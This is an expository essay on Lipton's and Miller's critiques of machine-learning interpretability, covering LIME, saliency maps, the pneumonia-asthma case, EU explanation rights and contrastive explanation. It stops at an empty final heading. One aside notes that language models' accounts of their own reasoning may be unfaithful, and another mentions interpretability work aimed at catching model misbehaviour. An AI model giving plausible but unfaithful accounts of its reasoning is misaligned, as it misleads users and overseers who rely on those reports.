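# Lipton's and Miller's critiques of interpretability: what human explanation requires and why machine learning often leaves it out

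## Opaque models and the demand for explanations

In machine learning, interpretability is a broad term for a person's ability to understand a model or its outputs. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for explaining those outputs to people. Interest in both surged in the mid-2010s, as machine-learning models came into use in medicine, criminal justice and finance. Two papers from those years criticized how researchers were approaching the work. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that nobody had settled what "interpretability" meant. Miller (2017) argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers were neglecting decades of scholarship on how people explain things to one another.

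Zachary Lipton and Tim Miller were then computer scientists, Lipton at the University of California, San Diego, and Miller at the University of Melbourne. Miller relies on a 1990 paper on explanation by the philosopher Peter Lipton. The two Liptons are easy to mix up because Miller's bibliography lists them one after the other.

### Models that people can read and models that they can't

Most of the models in dispute come from supervised learning, in which the developer starts with past cases whose outcomes are known. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The records gave 46 inputs for each patient (age, heart rate, blood tests and so on) and whether the patient died. A model is a formula that turns the inputs into a prediction. Training adjusts the numbers in the formula, called parameters, until the predictions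 match the known outcomes as closely as possible. A model can do well at that by memorising the cases, so the developer holds some back and tests the model on those. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and held out the other 4,352. The developer can do all this without anyone understanding the finished formula.

With some formulas, understanding seems to come free. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

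score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Logistic regression, a close relative, converts that score into a probability between 0 and 1. With either model, a doctor can look up the weight on asthma and see whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk. A small decision tree is even easier to follow. It is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is the patient's diastolic blood pressure over 150?) with a prediction at the end of each branch, so a reader can trace any patient's route through it.

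A neural network also multiplies and adds, but in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A large network has millions of weights, and a weight deep in the network connects one intermediate number to another rather than corresponding to an input such as asthma or age, so a doctor learns nothing from its value. These networks are called "black boxes" because people can observe the inputs and outputs but can't reason about what happens in between.

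Lipton questioned this contrast in an April 2015 post for the website KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, which later grew into his paper. His example was a linear model that predicts diabetes. With a handful of inputs, one can tell a patient that high sugar intake and body mass raised the score and that frequent exercise lowered it a little. But if the model has a million inputs and the evidence is spread thinly across all of them, such an explanation no longer gives a fair picture of the model, even though the arithmetic is still simple.

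### Explanations on offer around 2016

By then researchers had several ways to explain a network's predictions without making the network itself any more readable. These post-hoc explanations give useful information about a prediction after it has been made, but they need not show how the model works.

The popular tool for images was the saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed for networks that classify photographs. The method computes how much a slight change to each pixel would alter the score for "dog", then brightens the pixels with a large effect. If the model is behaving sensibly, the bright patch should fall on the dog.

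Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, offered a method that works on any model at all. They called it LIME, and it builds what researchers call a local surrogate: a simple model that imitates the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Suppose the case is a document. LIME makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, runs each copy through the original model and records the predictions. It then fits a small linear model to those results, counting the copies closest to the original document most heavily. Formally, for a case x and an original model f, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

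L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g imitates f, πₓ sets how much each copy counts according to its closeness to x, and Ω penalises complexity (in practice, a cap on the number of words). The weights in g are the explanation. For a patient whom the original model diagnoses with flu, LIME might list "sneeze" and "headache" as counting for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as counting against it.

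Saliency maps and LIME both produce a feature attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to one prediction. Another kind of explanation lists similar cases. A program compares the numbers in the network's inner layers for the new example with those for past examples, and returns the closest matches. A doctor then learns that the model classified this tumour as malignant because it resembles these other tumours.

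Ribeiro and colleagues showed why a classifier that scores well on held-out data may still need explaining. They trained one to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training documents, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On religious and atheist web pages, accuracy dropped to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned-up data did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by the held-out score would have picked the wrong model. That score was misleading because the held-out posts came from the same newsgroups as the training posts and shared their quirks.

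They also ran a small test with 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students saw ten predictions from a classifier of huskies and wolves, which the researchers had deliberately made flawed by training it only on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after LIME highlighted the snow. The number who named snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. It's a nice result, but the same students looked at the same pictures twice with no comparison group, and highlighting the snow was almost certain to reveal this particular flaw.

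In 2026 "interpretability" covers much more than this, including mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from input attribution because mechanistic work analyses a network's internal representations and mechanisms. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) turned the internal numbers of language models into readable text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic now directs much of its interpretability work at catching and diagnosing misbehaviour in its models.

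### Where the demand came from

Caruana and colleagues give a cautionary example from the mid-1990s, when a large American project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor). But a different program, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

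Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home would have been dangerous. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too, and they knew several ways to repair that. They decided against the networks because of other errors they might not know about. For example, if pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. Nobody had found such an error, but nobody could look for one by reading the network. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a weight that a person could see and change.

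Opaque models also raised concerns in lending and the courts. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Courts were using software to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and considered those predictions when deciding whom to release. A good accuracy score alone does not show whether such a program discriminates by race.

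In April 2016 the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), due to take effect in 2018. Article 22 restricts companies' use of automated processing alone to make decisions that significantly affect people. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, read these provisions as creating a right to an explanation, and warned that standard techniques might need a complete overhaul. Fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater, gave companies reason to pay attention. This legal reading was disputed, however, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) denied that the GDPR contains any legally binding right to explanation. Even if the right existed,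 someone still had to decide what would count as an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman suggested that it should at least describe how the inputs relate to the predictions, well enough to tell whether belonging to a minority changes an applicant's chance of a loan.

The American military also wanted explanations. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, set out a four-year programme for people such as intelligence analysts who have to decide what to do with an algorithm's recommendations. DARPA attributed the lack of explanations partly to AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of their steps, but they were expensive to build and broke easily. The learned models that replaced them worked better but were harder to explain.

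Those early systems had faced the same demand. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections by applying if-then rules that its builders had collected from specialists. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its first explanation feature was a debugging command that displayed the current rule. They turned this into a WHY command, which a physician could repeat to move from the current question up to the program's overall goal, and added a HOW command for going back down. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for such programs on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice ranked first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second to last, at −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for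 a course on medical computing, so they were hardly representative of the profession, but Teach and Shortliffe found no difference on these ratings between the subgroups they compared.

MYCIN's readable trace was not enough to explain its reasoning, because the system could not interpret questions in the context of a dialogue. Its developers found that a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the physician already knew. By the early 1980s their group included an educational psychologist, Randy Teach, who was running an experiment on how physicians explain their reasoning to one another. He took up the subject partly because he could find so little published about it.

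### Two different complaints

Lipton argues that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, yet researchers claim it for their models as if its meaning and importance were obvious. He says that anyone making such a claim should first define the term, and that anyone offering post-hoc explanations should state what the explanations are for and show that they serve that purpose.

Miller argues that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have studied for decades how people produce, choose and judge explanations. He says the field should build on that work because explaining a decision involves interacting with a person, and better computation alone won't make an explanation good.

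Lipton thinks the goal of interpretability is undefined. Miller thinks it is fairly clear, in that someone who asks why should come away understanding, but that researchers are ignoring what is already known about how people explain and understand things. The charge of ignoring this research is slightly overstated, since DARPA had reserved one team for the psychology of explanation the year before and had cited some of the same psychological research that Miller uses. The rest of its programme, however, was for building systems.

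Miller takes from Lipton the idea that explanation is post-hoc interpretability, and from another survey a definition of interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". He leaves Lipton's question about the purpose of that understanding largely unanswered. A team could satisfy Lipton with a definition, a stated purpose and a test, and still give a rejected loan applicant a list of forty weighted factors that no loan officer would offer as a reason. A team could also closely follow the psychological research Miller draws on, and produce explanations that customers find natural, without having decided whether the explanations should help customers catch the model's mistakes or reduce complaints.

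## Lipton's critique that "interpretability" has no single meaning

Lipton begins with the fact that researchers need only a model's predictions and the true outcomes to compute accuracy or AUC, so they can score any supervised model, whether or not people can understand it. If a hospital still wants an interpretation of a model that scores well, it must care about something the score doesn't measure. Lipton wants researchers to find out what that is before they offer an interpretation.

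Sometimes the training objective leaves out a goal because nobody can write it as a formula. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to pick productive people ethically and legally, but a developer can't directly optimise ethics. In the paper's 2018 journal version, Lipton adds that if people could express such goals as functions, developers might just train on them and consider the problem solved. In other cases the developer has the right goal, but the world changes between training and use.

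### Five goals

Lipton found five goals in the research literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk is a useful test case for all of them, although he discusses it only under transferability.

Many researchers say that people need interpretability before they can trust a model. Lipton replies that trust could mean several things. If it means confidence that the model predicts accurately, a good test score is enough, and the pneumonia networks had one. An interpretation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, a doctor might feel better for understanding a model even if that understanding has no practical use. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will do well at its real job. The pneumonia networks' job was to decide who could safely go home, and nobody who knew about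 the asthma pattern would have been confident that they could do it well.

He also considers trust as a willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong, as well as how many. Suppose that doctors and the model each misjudge 50 patients in 1,000, so both are 95% accurate. If they misjudge the same 50 patients, the hospital loses nothing by letting the model decide. But if any doctor would have judged the model's 50 correctly, the hospital has good reason to keep a doctor involved.

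Researchers often interpret supervised models in the hope of finding causes, but the models learn only associations. A simple regression can reveal a strong link between smoking and lung cancer, but with any such link, an unobserved factor could be causing both. The link between asthma and surviving pneumonia was real, but it would have been badly wrong to conclude that asthma protects the lungs. Lipton thinks researchers can hope, at most, for a hypothesis to test by experiment. In the asthma case, a sensible hypothesis would have been that early intensive care saves pneumonia patients.

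Transferability is whether a model still works outside the conditions in which it learned. Developers usually split their data at random, so the held-out asthmatics in the pneumonia records had gone to intensive care just like those in the training set, and the test score could not show that the prediction depended on that care. If a hospital then used the model to decide whom to admit, asthmatics would lose that care, and the prediction would become false.

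People can also deliberately make a model fail. Lipton mentions image classifiers that got photographs wrong after researchers altered the images too slightly for anyone to notice. In a more everyday case, a borrower who owes 3,000 dollars on a limit of 6,000 may improve her credit score by getting the limit raised to 10,000 and spending no more than before, because she is then using 30% of her limit instead of half. The 2016 paper says that such tricks don't fundamentally change a person's ability to repay. (The journal version says that they "may", which reverses the point and looks like an editing slip.) FICO chose a readable kind of model and helped publicise ways to raise one's score. A score is easier to game when borrowers know more about what it depends on, so a lender that makes its model more interpretable may make it less transferable.

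Lipton uses "informativeness" to mean that a model's purpose may be to help a person decide rather than to decide for them. He compares this to a PhD student asking her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the answer with what she already knows. A doctor who hears only "low risk" is in the same position, but if she hears "low risk, largely because of the asthma", she can see that she should ignore the prediction.

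The last goal is fairness. People who worry about racial discrimination tend to ask for interpretable models, because a good test score can't rule it out. Lipton gives a related example when he discusses trust. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to correct for racial bias in the training data or for the effect of sending still more officers to neighbourhoods it already over-polices.

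An explanation that serves one of these goals may not help with another. For example, a list of similar past patients gives a doctor useful information, but she can't infer causes from it.

### Three levels of transparency

Lipton then divides what researchers offer in response into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanations, which concern what else one can learn from it. Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts or to its training.

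A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could refer either to the size of the model or to the computation needed for one prediction, and the two can differ greatly. With a decision tree of depth 20, a doctor answers 20 yes-or-no questions to reach a prediction for one patient, which might take a couple of minutes. But each level doubles the number of leaves, so a full tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them, and reading one per second would take 12 days without a break. She could check any single prediction by hand and still have very little idea of what the tree predicts for patients in general.

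A linear model with 10,000 features needs 10,000 multiplications and as many additions for each prediction, which would take a person almost 28 hours at ten seconds per pair. A neural network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has only 13 parameters. Its predictions each take nine multiplications, nine additions and three uses of a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", which a person with a pencil can do in a few minutes. On this definition the network is more transparent than the linear model, and Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature.

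Lipton admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he says that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. Extreme cases are still clear, since nobody is going to simulate a network with a billion weights. But the tiny network and the huge linear model differ by less than three orders of magnitude in parameter count, so many models that people call readable could fall inside the range he leaves open.

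Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. This rules out a linear model whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed, however simple its arithmetic. Even when the inputs are ordinary facts about a patient, Lipton warns that the weights are fragile. His example is that the link between vaccination and flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for things like old age. Invented figures show how that can happen:

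| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Within each age group, vaccinated people catch flu less often. Over everyone together, they catch it more often, because most of them are old and old people catch more flu. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A linear model with vaccination as its only input would be

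flu risk = 0.092 + 0.072 × vaccinated

and a doctor reading it would see a vaccine that raises the risk by 7.2 percentage points. If the developer adds an input for old age and fits the model again by least squares, the weight on vaccination becomes −0.06, halfway between the ten-point benefit among the old and the two-point benefit among the young. The patients and their outcomes are exactly the same.

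Both weights correctly describe how vaccination relates to flu after accounting for the model's other inputs, if any. Reading a weight as the effect of the vaccine is a mistake, but a list of named weights makes it very tempting. Adding age fixes the problem here only because nothing else matters in the example. With real patients, adding another input, such as immunodeficiency, might change the weight again.

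Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained. For a linear model, mathematicians know how the error varies as the parameters change, and they can prove that training will settle on a single best solution, as long as no input merely repeats information in the others. This gives engineers some confidence about retraining the model automatically on new data. Nobody could offer such a guarantee for deep networks when Lipton was writing, even though the training methods worked very well in practice. A patient or a judge would probably gain little from such a proof, so this level of transparency suits a much smaller audience than the other two.

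Lipton adds that human beings have none of these forms of transparency.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

People explain their decisions afterwards, and Lipton says that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this sense. How someone makes a decision may be quite separate from how they explain it. Post-hoc explanation is also useful in practice because a developer can add it to an opaque model without reducing its accuracy. Lipton sorts such explanations into text, visualisation, local explanations and explanation by example.

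For text, he describes a system by Samantha Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and another puts the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. It therefore learned what people tend to say in such situations, and Lipton points out that its explanations may not be faithful to the first model's decisions, however plausible they sound. (The same doubt now hangs over language models' accounts of their own reasoning.)

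In the journal version, Lipton makes the broader complaint that researchers say what form an explanation takes, such as a sentence or a picture, but not what would make it correct. He says the field has "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by just asking people which explanations they preferred.

He makes the same complaint about visualisation. Researchers at Google altered photographs to raise the activity of chosen units inside an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals. Other researchers used the numbers from the sixth layer of a network to recover the original image with high fidelity, which shows that the layer had kept most of the information. Both results give some clue to what a network has learned, but Lipton argues that there was no rigorous standard for judging whether such pictures are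 right.

Local explanations describe what the model depends on near a single case. Saliency maps are one example, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas a linear model's weights are the same everywhere. The journal version also criticises LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. LIME's advantage over saliency maps is that it works on models without a computable gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each input). But people mostly used it on models that have gradients, where it is unclear what LIME provides beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient. For photographs, LIME scores patches of the image rather than single pixels, so the explanation may depend on how the user divides the picture. Lipton questions whether anyone can say which settings are correct without a defined objective.

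He is gentler about explanation by example, and remarks that doctors do something like it when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

### What he concludes

Lipton's best-known conclusion is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when the inputs are too heavily processed. Developers often have to accept one of these losses to match a network's accuracy. Networks can usually take nearly raw inputs, such as heart-rate readings, which are meaningful to a doctor. In Lipton's own earlier work on clinical records, linear models approached a network's accuracy only by losing decomposability. He grants that linear models seem to have the better record in studying the natural world, but he knows of no theoretical reason why that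 must be so.

He also warns against giving up accuracy for transparency without a good reason. A team might build a simple model to win doctors' trust in the short term and end up with worse health care in the long term. The preference for simple models might be nothing more than an institution's prejudice against new methods. (Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for simple models in high-stakes decisions, would later dispute that there is usually much accuracy to give up.)

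Of Lipton's warnings, the one about post-hoc explanations that developers tune to please people has aged best. A lender might test two explanations on refused applicants, one citing their income and the other their postcode. If applicants find the one about income more satisfying, the lender might adopt it without checking whether the model used income at all. Lipton says a developer might optimise for misleading but plausible explanations "deliberately or not". He compares this with college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

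### What exactly won't the doctor accept?

A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) challenged the usual argument for interpretable models. The title comes from an imaginary researcher's complaint that you can't just tell a doctor "my neural network says this patient has cancer". Lipton agrees that the discomfort is well founded, but he says the complaint is no basis for a field of research until someone finds out precisely what the doctor won't accept.

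A doctor might object because she can't tell when the network is likely to be wrong, or because she has to justify the treatment to the patient. Error rates for different types of patient might resolve the first objection but wouldn't help much with the second. Other demands may be impossible to meet. Lipton says that if borrowers insisted that a lender's software understand what a loan is, no interpretation method could make a supervised model acceptable, because it has no such understanding to reveal. He also thinks people blame neural networks for failings that all supervised learning shares. Linear models can't distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones either, and logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too.

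Lipton also responds to people who dismiss interpretability because human decisions aren't interpretable either. He doubts that they live by this view and never ask anyone for an explanation. Every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California, because they know how the world works. A linear model is simple, and a post-hoc method might even let it produce sentences, but it can't explain what in the world its predictions depend on. Lipton says nearly the opposite is true of human decision-makers.

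This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human explanations are worthless, but it does not show that the explanations are accurate, since people also ask for inaccurate things such as horoscopes. Lipton concedes that humans may lie and that their explanations may be incomplete, and in 2016 he suggested that deciding and explaining might be separate processes.

Lipton's main charge is that machine-learning researchers invoke doctors, judges and borrowers without asking them what they want. He offers this as his own experience, not as a finding. He thinks policy specialists did better, citing a workshop at New York University's law school that brought in people from medicine, journalism, policing and lending. He also noticed that machine-learning papers tended to cite European data law through a single article, which Goodman and Flaxman had written for machine-learning readers. A developer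 can build a classifier for ripe fruit without knowing much about the fruit trade, because everyone already agrees on what the classifier should do. Researchers have no such agreement about interpretability, and the conferences that matter most for careers in the field seldom published papers that tried to reach one.

### How much of this is about people

Both papers are about human understanding, but they contain rather little about humans. Lipton appeals to the limits of cognition when he defines simulatability, but he doesn't say how many steps a person can follow. He lists things that trust might mean but doesn't say which of them doctors have in mind. Neither paper reports an experiment on people, though Lipton later took part in a user study. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* cites an empirical evaluation of how comprehensible decision tables, trees and rules are, but only as an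 example of models that give information to human decision-makers, and it doesn't use the results in its argument.

This leaves a gap in Lipton's recommendations. He asks for evidence of usefulness only for post-hoc explanations, and says researchers can show directly that a model satisfies some form of transparency. But transparent models need evidence of usefulness too. Whether someone can simulate a model in reasonable time has to be tested with people, and by Lipton's own account, nobody wants transparency for its own sake. A hospital that adopts a readable model so that its doctors will catch errors like the asthma pattern should want evidence that they do catch them.

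### Do many meanings make a term unscientific?

Lipton thinks the literature suggests that "interpretability" is ill-defined and that claims about it may be "quasi-scientific". The alternative he considers is that everyone agrees on what the term means but nobody has written it down.

But a term can have several meanings and still be useful. Biologists define "species" in more than one way, for instance by interbreeding or by ancestry, and they still count species because they can say which definition they are using. Some of the researchers Lipton discusses had done roughly the same. He reports that Lou and colleagues described an intelligible model as one whose parts make sense individually, and that Ribeiro and colleagues called a model interpretable if a user could readily take it in as text or pictures. Although Ribeiro's definition is loose, both groups said what they meant. The two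 options Lipton offers therefore leave out a third, in which researchers use the term differently but define it.

Lipton's remedy, to define the term for each claim, fits this milder view. He doesn't propose abandoning the word or imposing one meaning on everyone. The harsher charge then applies only to researchers who call a model interpretable without defining the term, since no result could count against their claim. Lipton says this happened frequently, but this is an informed impression, since his paper gives no count, has about 30 references and doesn't describe a systematic search.

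The ambiguity does damage when someone proves a claim in one sense and then relies on it in another. Suppose a bank shows that its credit model is decomposable, with a named weight for every input, and announces that the model is interpretable and therefore fair. If one input is the applicant's postcode, anyone can read its weight, but the model may still be discriminating by race through where people live. Because the bank uses the word "interpretable", people can miss that it has shown only decomposability. This is a stronger reason for Lipton's rule than the worry about scientific status, and it holds even if most researchers define their terms carefully.

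### Explanations that people can contest

Lipton came closest to saying what the person receiving an explanation needs when he discussed European law. He asked how anyone could prove that an explanation given under the GDPR was "correct and not merely appeasing". The law also suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton inferred that a useful explanation would have to present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions and offer a natural way to contest those propositions and change the decision if they prove false.

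"We refused you because you missed three payments last year" meets the first condition because the applicant can check it against her bank statements, unlike "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria." The second condition matters because a checkable statement can still be wrong about the model. If the applicant proves that she never missed a payment and the lender still refuses her, then either the missed payments were not the real reason or nobody has acted on the correction. Lipton complained that little published research addressed contestability, yet he left both conditions out of the journal version, where he says only that a refused applicant might contest a flawed premise.

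In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the GDPR in case C-203/22, which involved the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. After an automated check by the agency, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The ruling contradicts the claim some scholars made in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation.

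The Court stated the purpose of the explanation, as Lipton wanted researchers to do. Its standard also comes close to his first condition, since a customer can hardly challenge a statement she cannot check. According to Data Protection Hub's case summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. Lipton would probably not object, since a customer could learn little from 10,000 weights.

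His worry about explanations that merely appease is harder to settle. The topics listed at the head of the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) include verifying the accuracy of the information the company provides. If a company says that trade secrets prevent it from explaining, it must show them to a court or supervisory authority, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a law firm's briefing. Someone outside the company may therefore see the secrets, but a judge who decides how much a customer may see is not testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

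The GDPR only partly meets Lipton's second condition. Article 22 gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene, but it does not require the decision to change if the explanation turns out to be false.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system listed in the law's Annex III significantly affects people and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the wording reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Annex III includes credit scoring. Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR in one respect,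 because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated and so would also cover a loan officer's decision that relies on a score. It is weaker when measured against Lipton's conditions. A bank could say that the score counted heavily and that the main elements were income and payment history, and the applicant would have a clear explanation with almost nothing in it to dispute. Article 86 also doesn't give her a way to get the decision changed.

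The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally been in force since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone apply from August 2026.

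Article 86 may not yet bind anyone in practice, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, among other rules. The amended law also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date, unless the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exemption covers every Annex III system in use today. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030, but a private bank that keeps its current credit model unchanged might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Its customers could still rely on the GDPR and the 2025 ruling if the decision was automated.

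## Miller on what people ask and which causes they accept

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications and drew four findings from the philosophy and psychology of explanation for researchers in explainable AI. Perhaps the most important, in his view, is that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A customer who asks why a bank refused her a loan usually wants to know why it didn't approve her instead. People also accept one or two causes as an explanation, even when an event has dozens. They don't always prefer the most likely explanation. Finally, they treat explaining as a conversation and leave out what the other person already knows.

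Miller writes mostly about everyday explanations of particular events, such as why a program labelled one photograph a spider. He distinguishes explaining an event from causal attribution, which is only finding its causes. He thinks much of explainable AI stops at causal attribution, which is often the easier part because the underlying model already contains the causes in a form developers can access. That is truer of programs that plan or follow rules than of the neural networks that worried Lipton.

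### Why this rather than that

In Miller's example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "Because she was hot" is good if the questioner expected her to leave the door closed. It is bad if he was wondering why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do that too. If he expected Michael to open the door, the answer probably has to mention Michael. Miller calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. A contrastive explanation cites what made the fact happen rather than the foil.

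Miller takes these terms from Peter Lipton's 1990 paper, *Contrastive Explanation*, along with a rule called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton illustrates the idea with a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for failing to store enough food. Both can be right, because the farmer is asking why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the official is asking why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

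The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule. To explain why P happened rather than Q, he said, we should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and explained that Monash had invited him. Peter Lipton imagines that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation still couldn't have caused a trip to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test, but it no longer explains his choice. Under the Difference Condition, it explains the choice only if Oxford didn't invite him. So explaining a choice also requires looking at the history of the rejected option.

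Miller applies the rule to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by a few simple features:

| | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

If the program labels a picture "fly" and the user asks why it didn't choose "beetle", the answer is that the animal has five eyes and a beetle has two. Its six legs don't explain the choice, because a beetle also has six. If the user expected a bee, the eyes are irrelevant, and the answer is that the animal has no stinger, or that it has two wings rather than four. If she expected a spider, the legs are a good answer. A feature attribution for the label "fly" might give the six legs a high score because they count against "spider", but someone who expected a beetle would learn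 nothing from it.

Contrastive questions are also easier to answer in full because, as Miller argues following Peter Lipton, one can explain a difference without knowing every cause of the fact. The foil in the question also shows the explainer which part of the program's behaviour the user hasn't understood.

Miller describes an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why each robot belonged to its category. Those describing the robots mentioned significantly more features, while those explaining picked out the features that distinguished one category from another. This supports Miller's claim that people explain things by contrast, although sorting things into categories invites comparison more than most situations do.

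### Foils and counterfactuals

Miller uses "counterfactual" for an imagined case in which a cause is missing. Some researchers use the word for the outcome that didn't happen, which Miller calls the foil. In the fly example, the foil is "beetle" and the counterfactual is "suppose it had had only two eyes." An explainer needs the counterfactual to find out whether the eyes affected the label at all, and the foil to decide whether the eyes are worth mentioning.

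Miller soon stopped keeping the terms apart. Miller (2018) built a formal model of contrastive explanation, which *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) later revised. In Miller's model, a contrast is "bi-factual" when both events happened, as with two pictures that got different labels, and "counterfactual" when the foil did not happen.

"Counterfactual explanation" has another meaning in explainable AI. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter and colleagues used the term for a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision. Such a statement contains a foil (approval, say) and a counterfactual in Miller's sense (a higher income), but it may not answer the question someone asked.

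A hypothetical lender gives applicants one point for every 1,000 dollars of income and five points for every year in their current job, and approves anyone with at least 50 points. An applicant who earns 32,000 dollars and has been in her job for two years gets 42 points, so the lender refuses her. It could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 dollars. That might be useful if she is about to get a raise, but it doesn't explain why her colleague with the same income got a loan. He scored 52 because he has been in his job for four years, and those two extra years explain the difference between them.

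### Does every "why" have a foil?

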